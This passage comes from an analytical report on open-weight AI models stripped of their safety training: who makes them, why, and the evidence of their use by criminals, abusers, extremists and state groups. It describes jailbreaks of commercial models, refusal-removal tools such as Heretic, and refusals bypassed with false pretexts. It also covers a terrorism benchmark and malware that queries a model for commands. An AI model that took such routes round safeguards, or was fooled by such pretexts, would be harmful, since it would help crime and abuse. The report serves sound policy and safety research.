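In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and adapt models on their own computers. They used software to sort 52,518 posts by topic, then closely analysed 134 of the most discussed posts on relevant topics, along with 2,270 comments. Members said they used open models to protect their privacy, experiment, avoid depending on a company that might change its service, and get around censorship.

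This study is the best evidence that people other than one outspoken programmer object to censorship, though it also suggests that such objections are only one reason among several. But it covers users of open models in general, many of whom may never have used a stripped one. The heavily discussed posts it draws on probably overrepresent subjects people argue about, and they end in January 2025, before Heretic existed.

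People also mean different things by "censorship". One person may object to a Chinese model that avoids the subject of Taiwan, and another to a model that won't write a murder scene for a detective novel. A third may want a straight answer to a harmless question, and NPR found that users complain when models refuse such questions. The last two are annoyed by a product, and a model that mistakenly refused fewer requests might satisfy them. Nobody has measured how many stripped models exist because of needless refusals, so this motive is a plausible inference.

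### Sex, fiction and security

The evidence for erotic role-play is stronger, because people have built products for it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin and colleagues, reports a search of seven directories of AI tools that found 52 web applications running on models without safeguards. Erotic role-play and storytelling were among their main uses. 10a Labs found 92 such applications on GitHub, most of them small personal projects with few followers. NPR reported that several people on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models.

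Those 92 applications are under 6% of the 1,643 that 10a Labs found. But general chatbots make up 37%, and a chatbot that refuses nothing will also write erotica, so erotica's real share of use is probably much higher. Some producers clearly have this use in mind, since at least one popular application runs on a model that its maker trained for explicit content. Lin and colleagues found that some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children.

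Stripped models are also used in security products, and about 16% of the applications in 10a Labs' data are cybersecurity tools. People who test a company's defences with its permission need to write working attacks, and a model that refuses can't help them. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in security research and in catching criminals, and Hunter suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

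Stokel-Walker found several stripped models on Hugging Face that their makers described as meant for offensive cybersecurity. The makers of one said that in tests it had written working ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. "Offensive security" is the normal term for authorised testing, but a criminal would look for the same features. The description therefore shows that the producer expects people to use the model for hacking, but not whether the producer cares if the hacking is authorised.

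### Curiosity and reputation

The main evidence for curiosity as a motive is the forum study, which found that members valued hands-on experimentation. The 61% of producers who stopped after one stripped model may have wanted to see whether they could make one, but they may equally have needed only one and shared it because uploading is free.

Reputation is even harder to establish as a motive. Hugging Face displays each model's likes and downloads, and some producers publish refusal rates, as if competing. One claims that its version of GLM-5.3 refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. Producers therefore have an incentive to show off, but no interview or survey shows that it drives many of them. Lee and colleagues also cite Longpre and colleagues, who described some makers of modified models as engaged in "artistic expression". That would cover a good deal of role-play fine-tuning.

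A desire to be useful explains redistributors' behavior better than any of these motives. The largest account responds to requests, and most of the models the third account converts have nothing to do with removing safeguards. A redistributor who wants popular models to run on cheap computers will end up spreading stripped models too, because people ask for them.

### Venice.ai and the money

Some companies now pay for stripped models or charge for access to them. Venice.ai runs a marketplace with 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and some it sells as uncensored. It commissioned one of the uncensored models from the creator of a well-known family of stripped models, who made it from a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. The stripped version reportedly refuses 2.2% of the time.

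Volunteers then made 73 compressed copies of the company-funded model, about thirty times the average for an original. Some of them also repackage and redistribute hobbyists' work.

Venice.ai also benefits from other people's free work, because one of the models it sells is a small GLM model that somebody processed with Heretic. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either the company's service or the model it commissioned. The company charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one meant for role-play. The higher price may reflect demand or a higher running cost.

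This market is recent. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. Less than a year later, heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) described a startup whose business is removing refusals from models, which helps security teams but also creates new opportunities for misuse. The startup launched a cheaper version of its AI that October (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*).

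Little of the money seems to reach producers. Lin and colleagues mention one web service with a reported 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. If half of them pay, it takes in about $140,000 a month. But the web applications they examined broke the licences of at least a quarter of the uncensored open models they used, and a business that ignores a model's licence is unlikely to be paying its maker. Some companies, such as Venice.ai, do commission models, and a few prolific producers may earn something. But income is a poor explanation for the hundreds of accounts that published one model and stopped.

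### Which models producers start from

In 10a Labs' data, 57% of the modified models derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Most of the rest have no identified origin. Meta's Llama accounts for about half of the Western group, followed by Google's Gemma and the Mistral family. Alibaba's Qwen makes up 80% of the Chinese group.

The share of new stripped models that started from Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since ranged from 43% to 51%. These quarterly figures include compressed copies, merges and datasets, so they partly reflect what redistributors chose to convert.

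10a Labs attributes the change to availability. It thinks producers use Qwen because it is popular, not because they have come to prefer Chinese models as such. It points out that the most prolific of the producers who favour Chinese models takes 61% of its starting models from Chinese families, while two other leading producers take 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones.

Three accounts are weak evidence. They show that prolific producers don't all share a preference, but each producer could still have one. Some might choose Chinese models to remove political restrictions that Western models don't have. A better test would compare stripped models with modified models of every kind. If the Chinese share rose equally in both groups, availability would explain the change. If it rose faster among stripped models, that would suggest that producers preferred Chinese models.

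Nobody has published that comparison, but the available numbers favour 10a Labs' explanation. In 2026, people uploaded more Qwen derivatives of all kinds in two days than stripped models from every family in a month. Qwen was popular with people who modify models in general, and only a small share of them strip models. Any developer whose model becomes widely used should expect producers to strip it, whatever country the model comes from.

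### Which attacker tier producers belong to

Most people who made stripped models up to March 2026 were probably skilled developers. About 640 accounts had published a stripped model before Heretic, when the work usually took a skilled developer's programming ability but not much money. Sokhansanj cites a team that used 2024 technology to remove most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200.

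The 415 or more accounts that appeared after Heretic are harder to assess. The law firm Akerman describes a *Financial Times* test in which a journalist used Heretic to strip Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The test involved one person, who may have had help, but it supports the view that ordinary users can now produce stripped models.

Fewer of the newcomers seem to have used Heretic than its reputation suggests. Producers published about 1,520 originals in the four and a half months after its release. If 54% of these were made with Heretic, the same share as in early 2026, and each user made an average of 4.6 models, then about 180 accounts made about 820 models with it. Even if all 180 were new, about 235 other newcomers used a different method or didn't name their tool.

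These numbers roughly limit the share of producers who are skilled developers or better. The share is 83% if only the 180 identifiable Heretic accounts belong to ordinary users, and 61% if all 415 newcomers are ordinary users. It would fall below half if, in addition, about 110 of the original 640 had only run a script that somebody else wrote. That many, roughly one in six, is quite possible because such scripts were circulating well before Heretic. Among people who published their first stripped model after November 2025, ordinary users may already be the majority.

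Nearly all producers seem to fall in the lowest two tiers, judging by their published work. They mostly modify small models, and few have published more than a handful. The main exceptions are the accounts that have posted stripped versions of models as large as GLM-5.3, a job that may take a professional team. But a published model shows only the minimum its maker can do, so an engineer from a leading AI company who strips a small model would look like a hobbyist in this data.

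## Weighing the evidence on criminals, abusers and extremists

Most producers of stripped models seem to be hobbyists, but people can do harm with models they didn't produce. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a crime can alter a model, download one that somebody else has altered, or misuse a commercial service. Making refusals harder to remove hinders people who alter models themselves. It hinders people who download stripped models only if nobody else manages to make one, and it doesn't affect people who misuse commercial services. The evidence on which method people use is much better for criminals than for sexual abusers or extremists.

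### Public applications built on stripped models

10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that use stripped models. It started with 44,705 candidate repositories and kept 1,643. It classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Programmers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

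Code on GitHub is weak evidence of crime. Whoever wrote a program may never have finished or used it, and someone who steals money with a program has good reason not to publish it. Few people seem to have noticed most of these projects. Together they had about 11,600 stars, of which 4,264 belonged to 109 applications built on one producer's models. The other projects averaged fewer than five stars each.

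The 25% figure also depends on a loose definition. 10a Labs counted repositories that only recommend a stripped model. Its "explicitly malicious" group covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include erotica that is legal in most countries.

10a Labs used an AI model for the sorting, as it did for its count of models, and nobody checked the results. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, had a small AI model sort crime-forum discussions in a similar way. About 80% of the threads it marked as relevant were relevant, but it almost always assigned them to the wrong subcategory. 10a Labs may have used a better model, but that model also had to make a fine distinction, between malicious and ambiguous applications.

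Human reviewers got a very different result. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these (6%) to be malicious, of which eleven were for erotic role-play and three for erotic storytelling. None were for hacking, whereas 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators.

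Some of that gap may reflect real growth, since 10a Labs' data run into March 2026 and the earlier study came out in August 2025. But 10a Labs also searched for words that describe applications, while Lin and colleagues searched only for model names. Searching for descriptions will find more programs advertised as hacking tools.

Even in the clearest cases, the application's developer did not tamper with the model's weights. 10a Labs describes one person who maintains a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both running on a model whose safeguards somebody else had removed. The developer made the tools malicious through the model's instructions and the design of the surrounding program. 10a Labs found the same pattern in the other hacking tools and malware generators.

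These developers can program, but they depend on a few producers of stripped models. One family of these models powers 499 of the 1,643 applications. People who use the applications need even less skill. In 110 cases, the code connects a stripped model to the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with it by sending ordinary messages.

### What "WormGPT" runs on

Criminals also sell AI services to one another. *Malla* (2024), by Lin, Cui and colleagues, was the first systematic study of this trade. It examined 212 cases and identified eight models behind them. Some sellers misused the paid interfaces of public models, while others sold access to an uncensored one. Customers could use these services to write malware, phishing emails or scam websites. The research dates from 2023, so the models are out of date, but sellers still use both methods.

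The best-known of these products is WormGPT, which launched in June 2023. According to The Decoder, it ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model. GPT-J came without refusal training, so WormGPT's sellers had no safeguard to remove.

Other sellers have since reused the WormGPT name. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks traced two later versions. One passes customers' requests to xAI's Grok through its paid interface, and the other runs on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The Decoder reports that both use the system prompt to get around the models' safeguards. The seller who used Mixtral could have altered its weights but apparently didn't. CyberScoop treats these two versions as unusually simple and says that sellers usually assemble a "WormGPT" from open-source models and other tools.

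Hughes and colleagues found a forum post by the apparent developers of a much-publicised criminal chatbot, possibly WormGPT, who had taken it off the market. The developers said it ran on GPT-J and that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT. They had a reason to play the product down, because they were complaining about press coverage at the time, but experienced forum members had already reached the same conclusion.

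Security companies mostly agree that criminals depend on other people's models. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a service advertised as an independent model, actually relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the market had settled on sellers who jailbreak commercial platforms. Rapid7 also lists fine-tuned open-weight models among the products criminals sell, so some sellers may alter weights themselves or buy from people who do.

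| Product | Model behind it | Why it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original WormGPT | GPT-J | The model had no refusal training |
| Later version of WormGPT | Grok, through a paid interface | Jailbreak |
| Another later version | Mixtral | Jailbreak |
| Xanthorox | Commercial models | Jailbreak |

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disagrees and calls WormGPT and another product, KawaiiGPT, purpose-built malicious models. The difference may be mostly one of wording, because someone can build a product for crime around a model that wasn't made for crime. Security companies have a commercial interest in making criminals look capable, so it is more believable when several of them describe the technology as borrowed.

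Sellers who jailbreak commercial models could instead download a free open-weight model with its safeguards already removed, but a commercial model is usually better, and they don't need to own or rent the computers that run it. The drawback is that the provider can fix the jailbreak or close the account. Sellers would have more reason to switch if providers got better at detecting them or if open-weight models caught up.

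### What criminals say to each other

Hughes and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether criminals find any of this useful. They selected 97,895 AI-related threads, begun between November 2022 and December 2025, from a collection of more than 100 million posts on crime forums and chat channels. They analysed about 3,200 threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later added data up to July 10, 2026.

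Forum members were fascinated by what Hughes and colleagues call "Dark AI", meaning chatbots sold to criminals as having no safeguards. But they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products to learn hacking or write working malware. Interest has declined since early 2024.

Most people on the forums who used AI used mainstream products. They generated articles for websites that earn advertising money, ran social media bots and wrote messages for romance scams. From January 2026, many adopted Anthropic's Claude for ordinary programming, as legitimate software developers were doing. Little of this requires a model with its safeguards removed. For example, a request for an affectionate message gives a chatbot no reason to refuse, because it usually doesn't reveal that the sender plans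 to ask the recipient for money.

Refusals did get in the way of other requests. After late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for commercial models were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and much less capable, and running them took a lot of computing power. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards deter large-scale misuse by beginners even when a determined person can get around them.

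That conclusion may not hold for long. The forum data end seven weeks before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 and a startup began renting out a version stripped of its safeguards. A criminal can now pay $20 a month for a strong model that rarely refuses, which addresses the complaints about both quality and hardware.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) measured how often fraudsters mention AI, using 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. Only 1,102 of them (0.30%) contained any of the study's AI search terms, although the monthly number rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT.

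The hacking community accounted for 62% of these mentions. The communities devoted to attacking banks and laundering money had eight mentions between them in almost eight years. AI terms appeared in about 1% of the hacking community's content and less elsewhere, so Sundriyal and colleagues overstate their case when they write that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge.

The search found 109 matches for names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, and 968 for general-purpose models. These counts are not a comparison of stripped and commercial models, because the general-purpose group includes Llama, an open-weight family, and Ollama, which people use to run models at home. The search also had no terms for Qwen, DeepSeek or "abliterated", so it could have missed a post about an abliterated Qwen model.

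In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for stripped models by name. They collected 16,106 listings, but filtering and a manual check left only 32 about uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted services. In the other twelve, skilled users explained how to build a free alternative to services like WormGPT by running an uncensored model at home. This is good evidence that some criminals download such models and help others do the same. It doesn't show that they strip the models themselves, and the search would have missed sellers who kept their model's name secret.

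Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is more alarming. It reports that attackers are moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google draws on break-ins investigated by its subsidiary Mandiant and on activity it observes on its Gemini models. Attackers whose victims hire professional investigators are probably more capable than those who chat on open forums, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see into closed groups. Both accounts could therefore be right about different criminals.

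Google's evidence is also better suited to finding misuse of commercial models, because Google can see what people ask Gemini but not what they ask a model on their own computer. Still, commercial models are enough for some serious crimes. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren describes a low-skilled intruder who relied on them to break into a number of companies.

Current evidence suggests that most criminals who use AI misuse commercial services, and a smaller number download altered or unprotected models. Few seem to alter models themselves. More could start if other sources disappeared, but criminals gain little by removing a model's safeguards while copies without them are free.

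### Sexual abuse and harassment

Uncensored models are much more often meant for sexual content than for hacking. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of 11,598 uncensored models for keywords and found 3,446 meant for adult role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Much of that role-play is fiction that involves only consenting adults and harms nobody, but the same models can also produce sexual material about children.

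One example is the role-play service with 14,000 active users, which hosted prompts associated with child sexual abuse, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. The company bans these prompts and has begun to remove them, but some users have found ways around the ban. It runs two stripped models under its own names, which Lin and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide where the models came from. Its customers may not know they are using an altered model, and they don't need the skill to make one.

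The number of paying customers is hard to estimate. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners said they had bought a membership since September 2023. They treat that as a minimum, because most customers of such a service would have no reason to announce it.

The evidence that abusers alter models is more direct for image generators. Hughes and colleagues cite research from Anglia Ruskin University in Britain, which found that communities of child abusers retrain models with LoRA adapters, partly to get around built-in restrictions and partly to fit the models to their own purposes. Legitimate hobbyists also use LoRA to adapt image generators.

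People who train adapters are skilled developers by Tse and colleagues' definitions. Others in a community don't need that skill if members share the finished files. The research shows that abusers use the method, but Hughes and colleagues don't say how many people train adapters or how many others use them.

Retraining of this kind is a problem for safeguards that rely on filtered training data. Members of an abuse community may already have the illegal images that the developer excluded, whereas someone who wants help growing a pathogen may have no expert material to train a model on.

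Other abusers don't need an altered model. In early 2026, people used the image generator in Grok, which is built into the social network X, to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. They could do this because xAI had released the generator with very few restrictions on sexual content. Hughes and colleagues contrast this with abuse that depends on specialists, who can do severe harm, whereas a product that makes such images on request gives every user the same ability.

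Specialists sell content that mainstream AI products refuse to make. In 2023, a forum member offered nude images of any woman, at $1 for one or $40 for 50, made with an AI system that the seller and three partners said they had created. Buyers only had to pay, so the four sellers' skill mattered far more than their customers' skill.

Hughes and colleagues see such services as a sign that safeguards work to some extent, since people would have less reason to pay if free products made the same images. They suggest tracking prices to measure how well safeguards hold up. But prices could also fall because computing gets cheaper or competition increases, and at $1 a picture the barrier was already low.

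### How models respond to terrorist requests

In July 2026, Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, published results from a pilot of the organisation's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were stripped versions published by third parties, which the testers compared with the standard versions.

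The testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. Each prompt was a single written question, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. They worded requests in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be a researcher.

They also tried to account for what anyone could find online. For each prompt, an AI agent ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They then graded how much the model's answer added to those results.

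About a third of the responses gave real help with building weapons or preparing mass killings, beyond what the web searches had found. Models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the user mentioned a harmful aim and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected.

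The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but they were only two of the 27 models, so they can't explain the overall result. If every model answered the same number of prompts, the pair would account for at most about 7 of the 33 percentage points, even if all their responses gave real help. The other 25 models would still have given real help in about 28% of their responses.

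An extremist who is willing to lie can therefore get a lot of help from an unaltered model. A model stripped of its safeguards removes the need to lie and also answers the requests that unaltered models refuse most reliably, such as those about explosives.

Hadley describes all the figures as lower bounds, because real users can rephrase a question or keep pressing. That is fair if the figures are meant to show how often models would eventually answer someone who persisted. But some of the answers went to a self-described researcher, and people will disagree about whether a model should have refused those. The benchmark also grades only text, so it can't show whether a person could carry out the instructions. Testing that requires trials with people.

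The results on weapons need similar care. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on, including some for explosives. But a model needed only one such answer out of roughly 90 to count among the 15. The category also combines explosives, which terrorists use regularly, with nuclear weapons, which no terrorist has ever built, so a developer worried about biological weapons would need the results for biology alone.

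### What extremists have been seen to do

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of incidents. By July 2026, it listed more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone had used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths.

The record shows that violent extremists have used AI, but not how much difference it made. A search engine might have answered an attacker's questions equally well, and the deaths might have happened anyway. The totals also don't separate models stripped of their safeguards from ordinary ones, so they don't show whether any attacker altered a model or downloaded an altered copy.

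Investigators are also less likely to discover the use of a stripped model. A company that runs a commercial chatbot can keep records of conversations and give them to the police. If an extremist runs a model on a laptop, the police may learn of it only by seizing and searching that laptop. Court cases also describe what people did months or years earlier, often before Heretic existed.

Some terrorism researchers, including Andrew Glazzard, doubt that generative AI will change much. They argue that it makes terrorists somewhat more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley agrees with most of this but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion, because a model with its safeguards removed, running on a private computer, is all of those things, and no company can observe the user or cut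 off access.

Hadley's reply is persuasive for small models, which anyone with a decent laptop can run. It is less persuasive for the most capable models, because an extremist would need expensive hardware to run them or a hosting company that can see the requests. Terrorists also may not have adopted a technology that would suit them. Hadley notes that even ordinary businesses have been slow to adopt AI and that terrorist organisations are not obviously quicker.

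Hadley worries more about individuals who radicalise themselves online. They may never ask for a weapon design, but a model could still help them choose a target, ease their doubts or treat their plan as serious when nobody else would, and these small effects can add up over a long conversation. Most of them are probably ordinary users who would choose whichever model is easiest to get.

There is at least one public example of someone training a model on extremist material. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes a chatbot on GitHub that imitates Adolf Hitler. Its developer used LoRA to train a very small model, with about 410 million weights, on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The chatbot answered nearly all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, while two ordinary models refused more than 90% of them.

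The original model had no proper safeguards, so the developer didn't need to remove any. The developer could be a neo-Nazi or somebody making a tasteless joke, and the code doesn't show which. A model that small could produce propaganda in Hitler's style, but it would be of little use for planning an attack.

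## Weighing the evidence on state programs

Governments can spend far more on AI than any gang or extremist cell, but there are few publicly documented cases of people working for a government using an open-weight model. Of the four best-documented cases, only one probably involved a model whose safeguards had been removed, and someone outside the operation had removed them.

### A Chinese military chatbot

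*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper in which six researchers explained how they turned Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering and processing military intelligence. Two of the institutions involved belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 military dialogues. They reported that ChatBIT beat some other models, but didn't explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put it into service.

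Their paper is strong evidence that they adapted Llama but weak evidence that the adapted model worked well. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the dialogues "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens in most models' training data. That comparison is unfair, because developers use those trillions for pretraining and far fewer tokens for fine-tuning. If the dialogues averaged 500 tokens, the researchers had about 50 million tokens, a sixth of what O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. That is plenty to change how a model answers, but perhaps too little to teach it a new field.

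The researchers probably had no refusal training to remove. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 but give the release date of the first Llama, which Meta published without refusal training. Llama 2 came in versions with and without it. Meta's licence forbids military use, but a licence doesn't change how a model behaves, and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the ban is hard to enforce. Two researchers at a state-owned Chinese aircraft maker also used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

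Fine-tuning a model of this size takes a skilled developer. The researchers' work required no more than that, although the army behind them could afford far more.

### A propaganda network with its own servers

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. Most pose as news outlets and carry articles that a language model has rewritten to favour Russia. Recorded Future, a security company, thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the network's AI servers.

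The company also considers it very likely that CopyCop runs uncensored Llama models on those servers. Dougan mentioned such a model at a public event in Moscow, and a script he showed on French television calls Ollama, the program for running models at home. The evidence for which exact models CopyCop uses is much weaker. One published article still contained a chatbot message that gave January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model with a similar cutoff, then named the two most popular uncensored versions.

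If that guess is right, CopyCop relies on models that other people stripped and published. Dougan asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune a model on, but there is no evidence that he fine-tuned one. An ordinary user can download and run a stripped model, although automating hundreds of websites takes some programming.

The network probably did not need a stripped model, because other pro-Russian operators have done similar work with commercial ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the Russian network Rybar used ChatGPT to write batches of comments for accounts on X and Telegram. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into radio news. Claude refused only the most aggressive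 request, to name real people as militants, and the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead.

CopyCop runs its own models, so it doesn't risk a provider closing its accounts, but the quality of its output suffers. Its operators left chatbot messages in published articles and struggled to get text in the format their software needed. Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals damaged the models, but models with only 8 billion weights, like the two it named, might well make such mistakes even with their refusals intact.

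### Malware that asks a model for commands

In July 2025, CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) warned of emails disguised as messages from a Ukrainian ministry that carried a malicious program called LAMEHUG. The program sends a written request to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and runs the commands the model returns, whereas most malware already contains its commands. Qwen's commands collect details about the victim's computer and copy documents, which the program then sends to the attackers. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists it as the first known malware to query language models during an attack.

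CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, linked the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group that Russian intelligence controls. Google Threat Intelligence Group names APT28 without that qualification.

The attackers used the ordinary Qwen model with its safeguards intact. They had no reason to remove them, because system administrators ask for the same kinds of commands every day. Hugging Face's servers ran the model, and the program reached it there, probably with stolen access keys, so Hugging Face could have cut the attackers off by cancelling the keys. The attack shows skill in breaking into computers but almost none in working with models.

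### A campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

A case OpenAI reported in February 2026 comes closer to showing what a state group does when a model refuses. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to edit a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead.

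The user's reports described a much larger programme of harassment and propaganda, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local computers. CyberScoop infers that the group probably used a different model to prepare the campaign against Takaichi. Nobody has established whether the local models still had their safeguards, or whether they would have refused the request with those safeguards intact.

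The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The campaign then attracted almost no attention, with single-digit views for its YouTube videos and 108 for its most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv. But ChatGPT would not necessarily have made it a success. In other operations, OpenAI found that an account's popularity mattered more than the AI-written content it posted.

| Case | How certain the main facts are | Did anyone remove safeguards? | Was removal needed? | Skill with models |
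|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | High that the researchers adapted Llama, from their own paper; unknown whether anyone used it | No sign of it | No | Skilled developer |
| CopyCop | Recorded Future considers self-hosted, stripped models very likely; the exact models are a guess | Very likely, but somebody else did | Probably not | Ordinary user |
| LAMEHUG | High for the model; moderate to high for APT28 | No | No | Ordinary user |
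| Campaign against Takaichi | High that it took place; the use of local models rests on the user's own reports | Unknown | Unclear | Skilled developer |

### Going to great lengths for commercial models

AI companies have published far more cases in which state groups used commercial models. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. One group, whose activity matches public reporting on the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations. Whenever security software detected the group's malware, AI agents modified it until the software no longer recognised it.

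The effort some groups make to keep their access is better evidence of their preferences than the number of cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try out a script that automatically registers premium accounts, solves the tests meant to block automated sign-ups, and cancels the subscriptions. Another pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in 2025 that when Gemini refused to help one China-linked hacker attack a computer, the hacker claimed to be taking part in a security competition and got an answer. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used ChatGPT to edit images for propaganda, although ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a dissident.

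These groups could have downloaded a stripped model for free, without opening an account or inventing a cover story. They must have thought the commercial models were worth the effort, most likely because those models were better. But nearly all of these cases predate the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, so the groups' preference for commercial models may already be weaker.

Commercial models also expose their users. An Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google used that information to disrupt the group's campaign. After a mistake like that, a competent spy agency would consider moving its sensitive work to a local model. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that attackers now use both commercial and open-weight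 models to study software flaws and write malware, but gives no figures for either.

### What provider logs leave out

Much of the public evidence on state hackers' use of AI comes from AI companies' own security analyses, as Bengio and colleagues note. These companies can't see what people ask a model that runs on a government's own computers.

The four open-weight cases all came to light in other ways. ChatBIT's makers published a paper. CopyCop's operator talked about his methods in public, and his software left traces on the websites. Investigators recovered LAMEHUG and found the model's name in its code. The campaign against Takaichi is known only because someone who had local models available still used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. A careful group that worked only on its own computers would have made none of these mistakes.

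State programs could therefore be using local models more than commercial ones, even if a large majority of publicly known cases involve commercial models. Suppose AI companies catch one in five state operations on their services, while outsiders discover one in a hundred that use local models. Twenty known commercial cases and two known local ones would then represent 100 commercial operations and 200 local ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the public count can't be corrected for them.

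The same bias affects estimates of skill. The local cases that outsiders have found involve people who were careless or did not want to hide, while the most capable programs are probably careful and secretive. There is no public case of a government retraining an open-weight model to help build weapons. But such a project would be secret and would leave no trace with the model's developer, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no government has tried.

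### Why safeguards hardly matter to a major state

A major state doesn't depend on a foreign developer's released model. Chinese companies make DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and China's government could ask one of them for a version without safeguards. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", because Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate so much.

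A state with a major military could also retrain a released model for as long as it liked. Renting enough chips to retrain a model with 3 trillion weights would cost about $3.5 million for six months, which such a state could easily afford. It also employs people who can run the training, and its weapons laboratories may hold the material that a developer filtered out. If it preferred a private model, it could try to steal the weights, as the most capable attackers on RAND's scale might.

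A state with that much expertise would also gain less from the model's answers. A government laboratory that has grown dangerous pathogens for decades doesn't need the model to explain the basics, though it might still use it to speed up routine work.

This argument is convincing for a national program with the state's full support. Releasing a model can still help a major state, since ChatBIT's makers clearly found Llama useful. But Llama would have been just as useful to them with stronger refusals, because they could have removed those during the fine-tuning they were already doing.

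The argument is weaker for an individual office within a major state. The police-linked user was part of an operation with hundreds of staff, yet asked an American chatbot for planning help. Such an office may have no engineers who can retrain a model, and its requests for them may get no priority. It could still download a copy with the refusal training already removed, so that training would not stop it for long.

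### Smaller states, contractors and proxies

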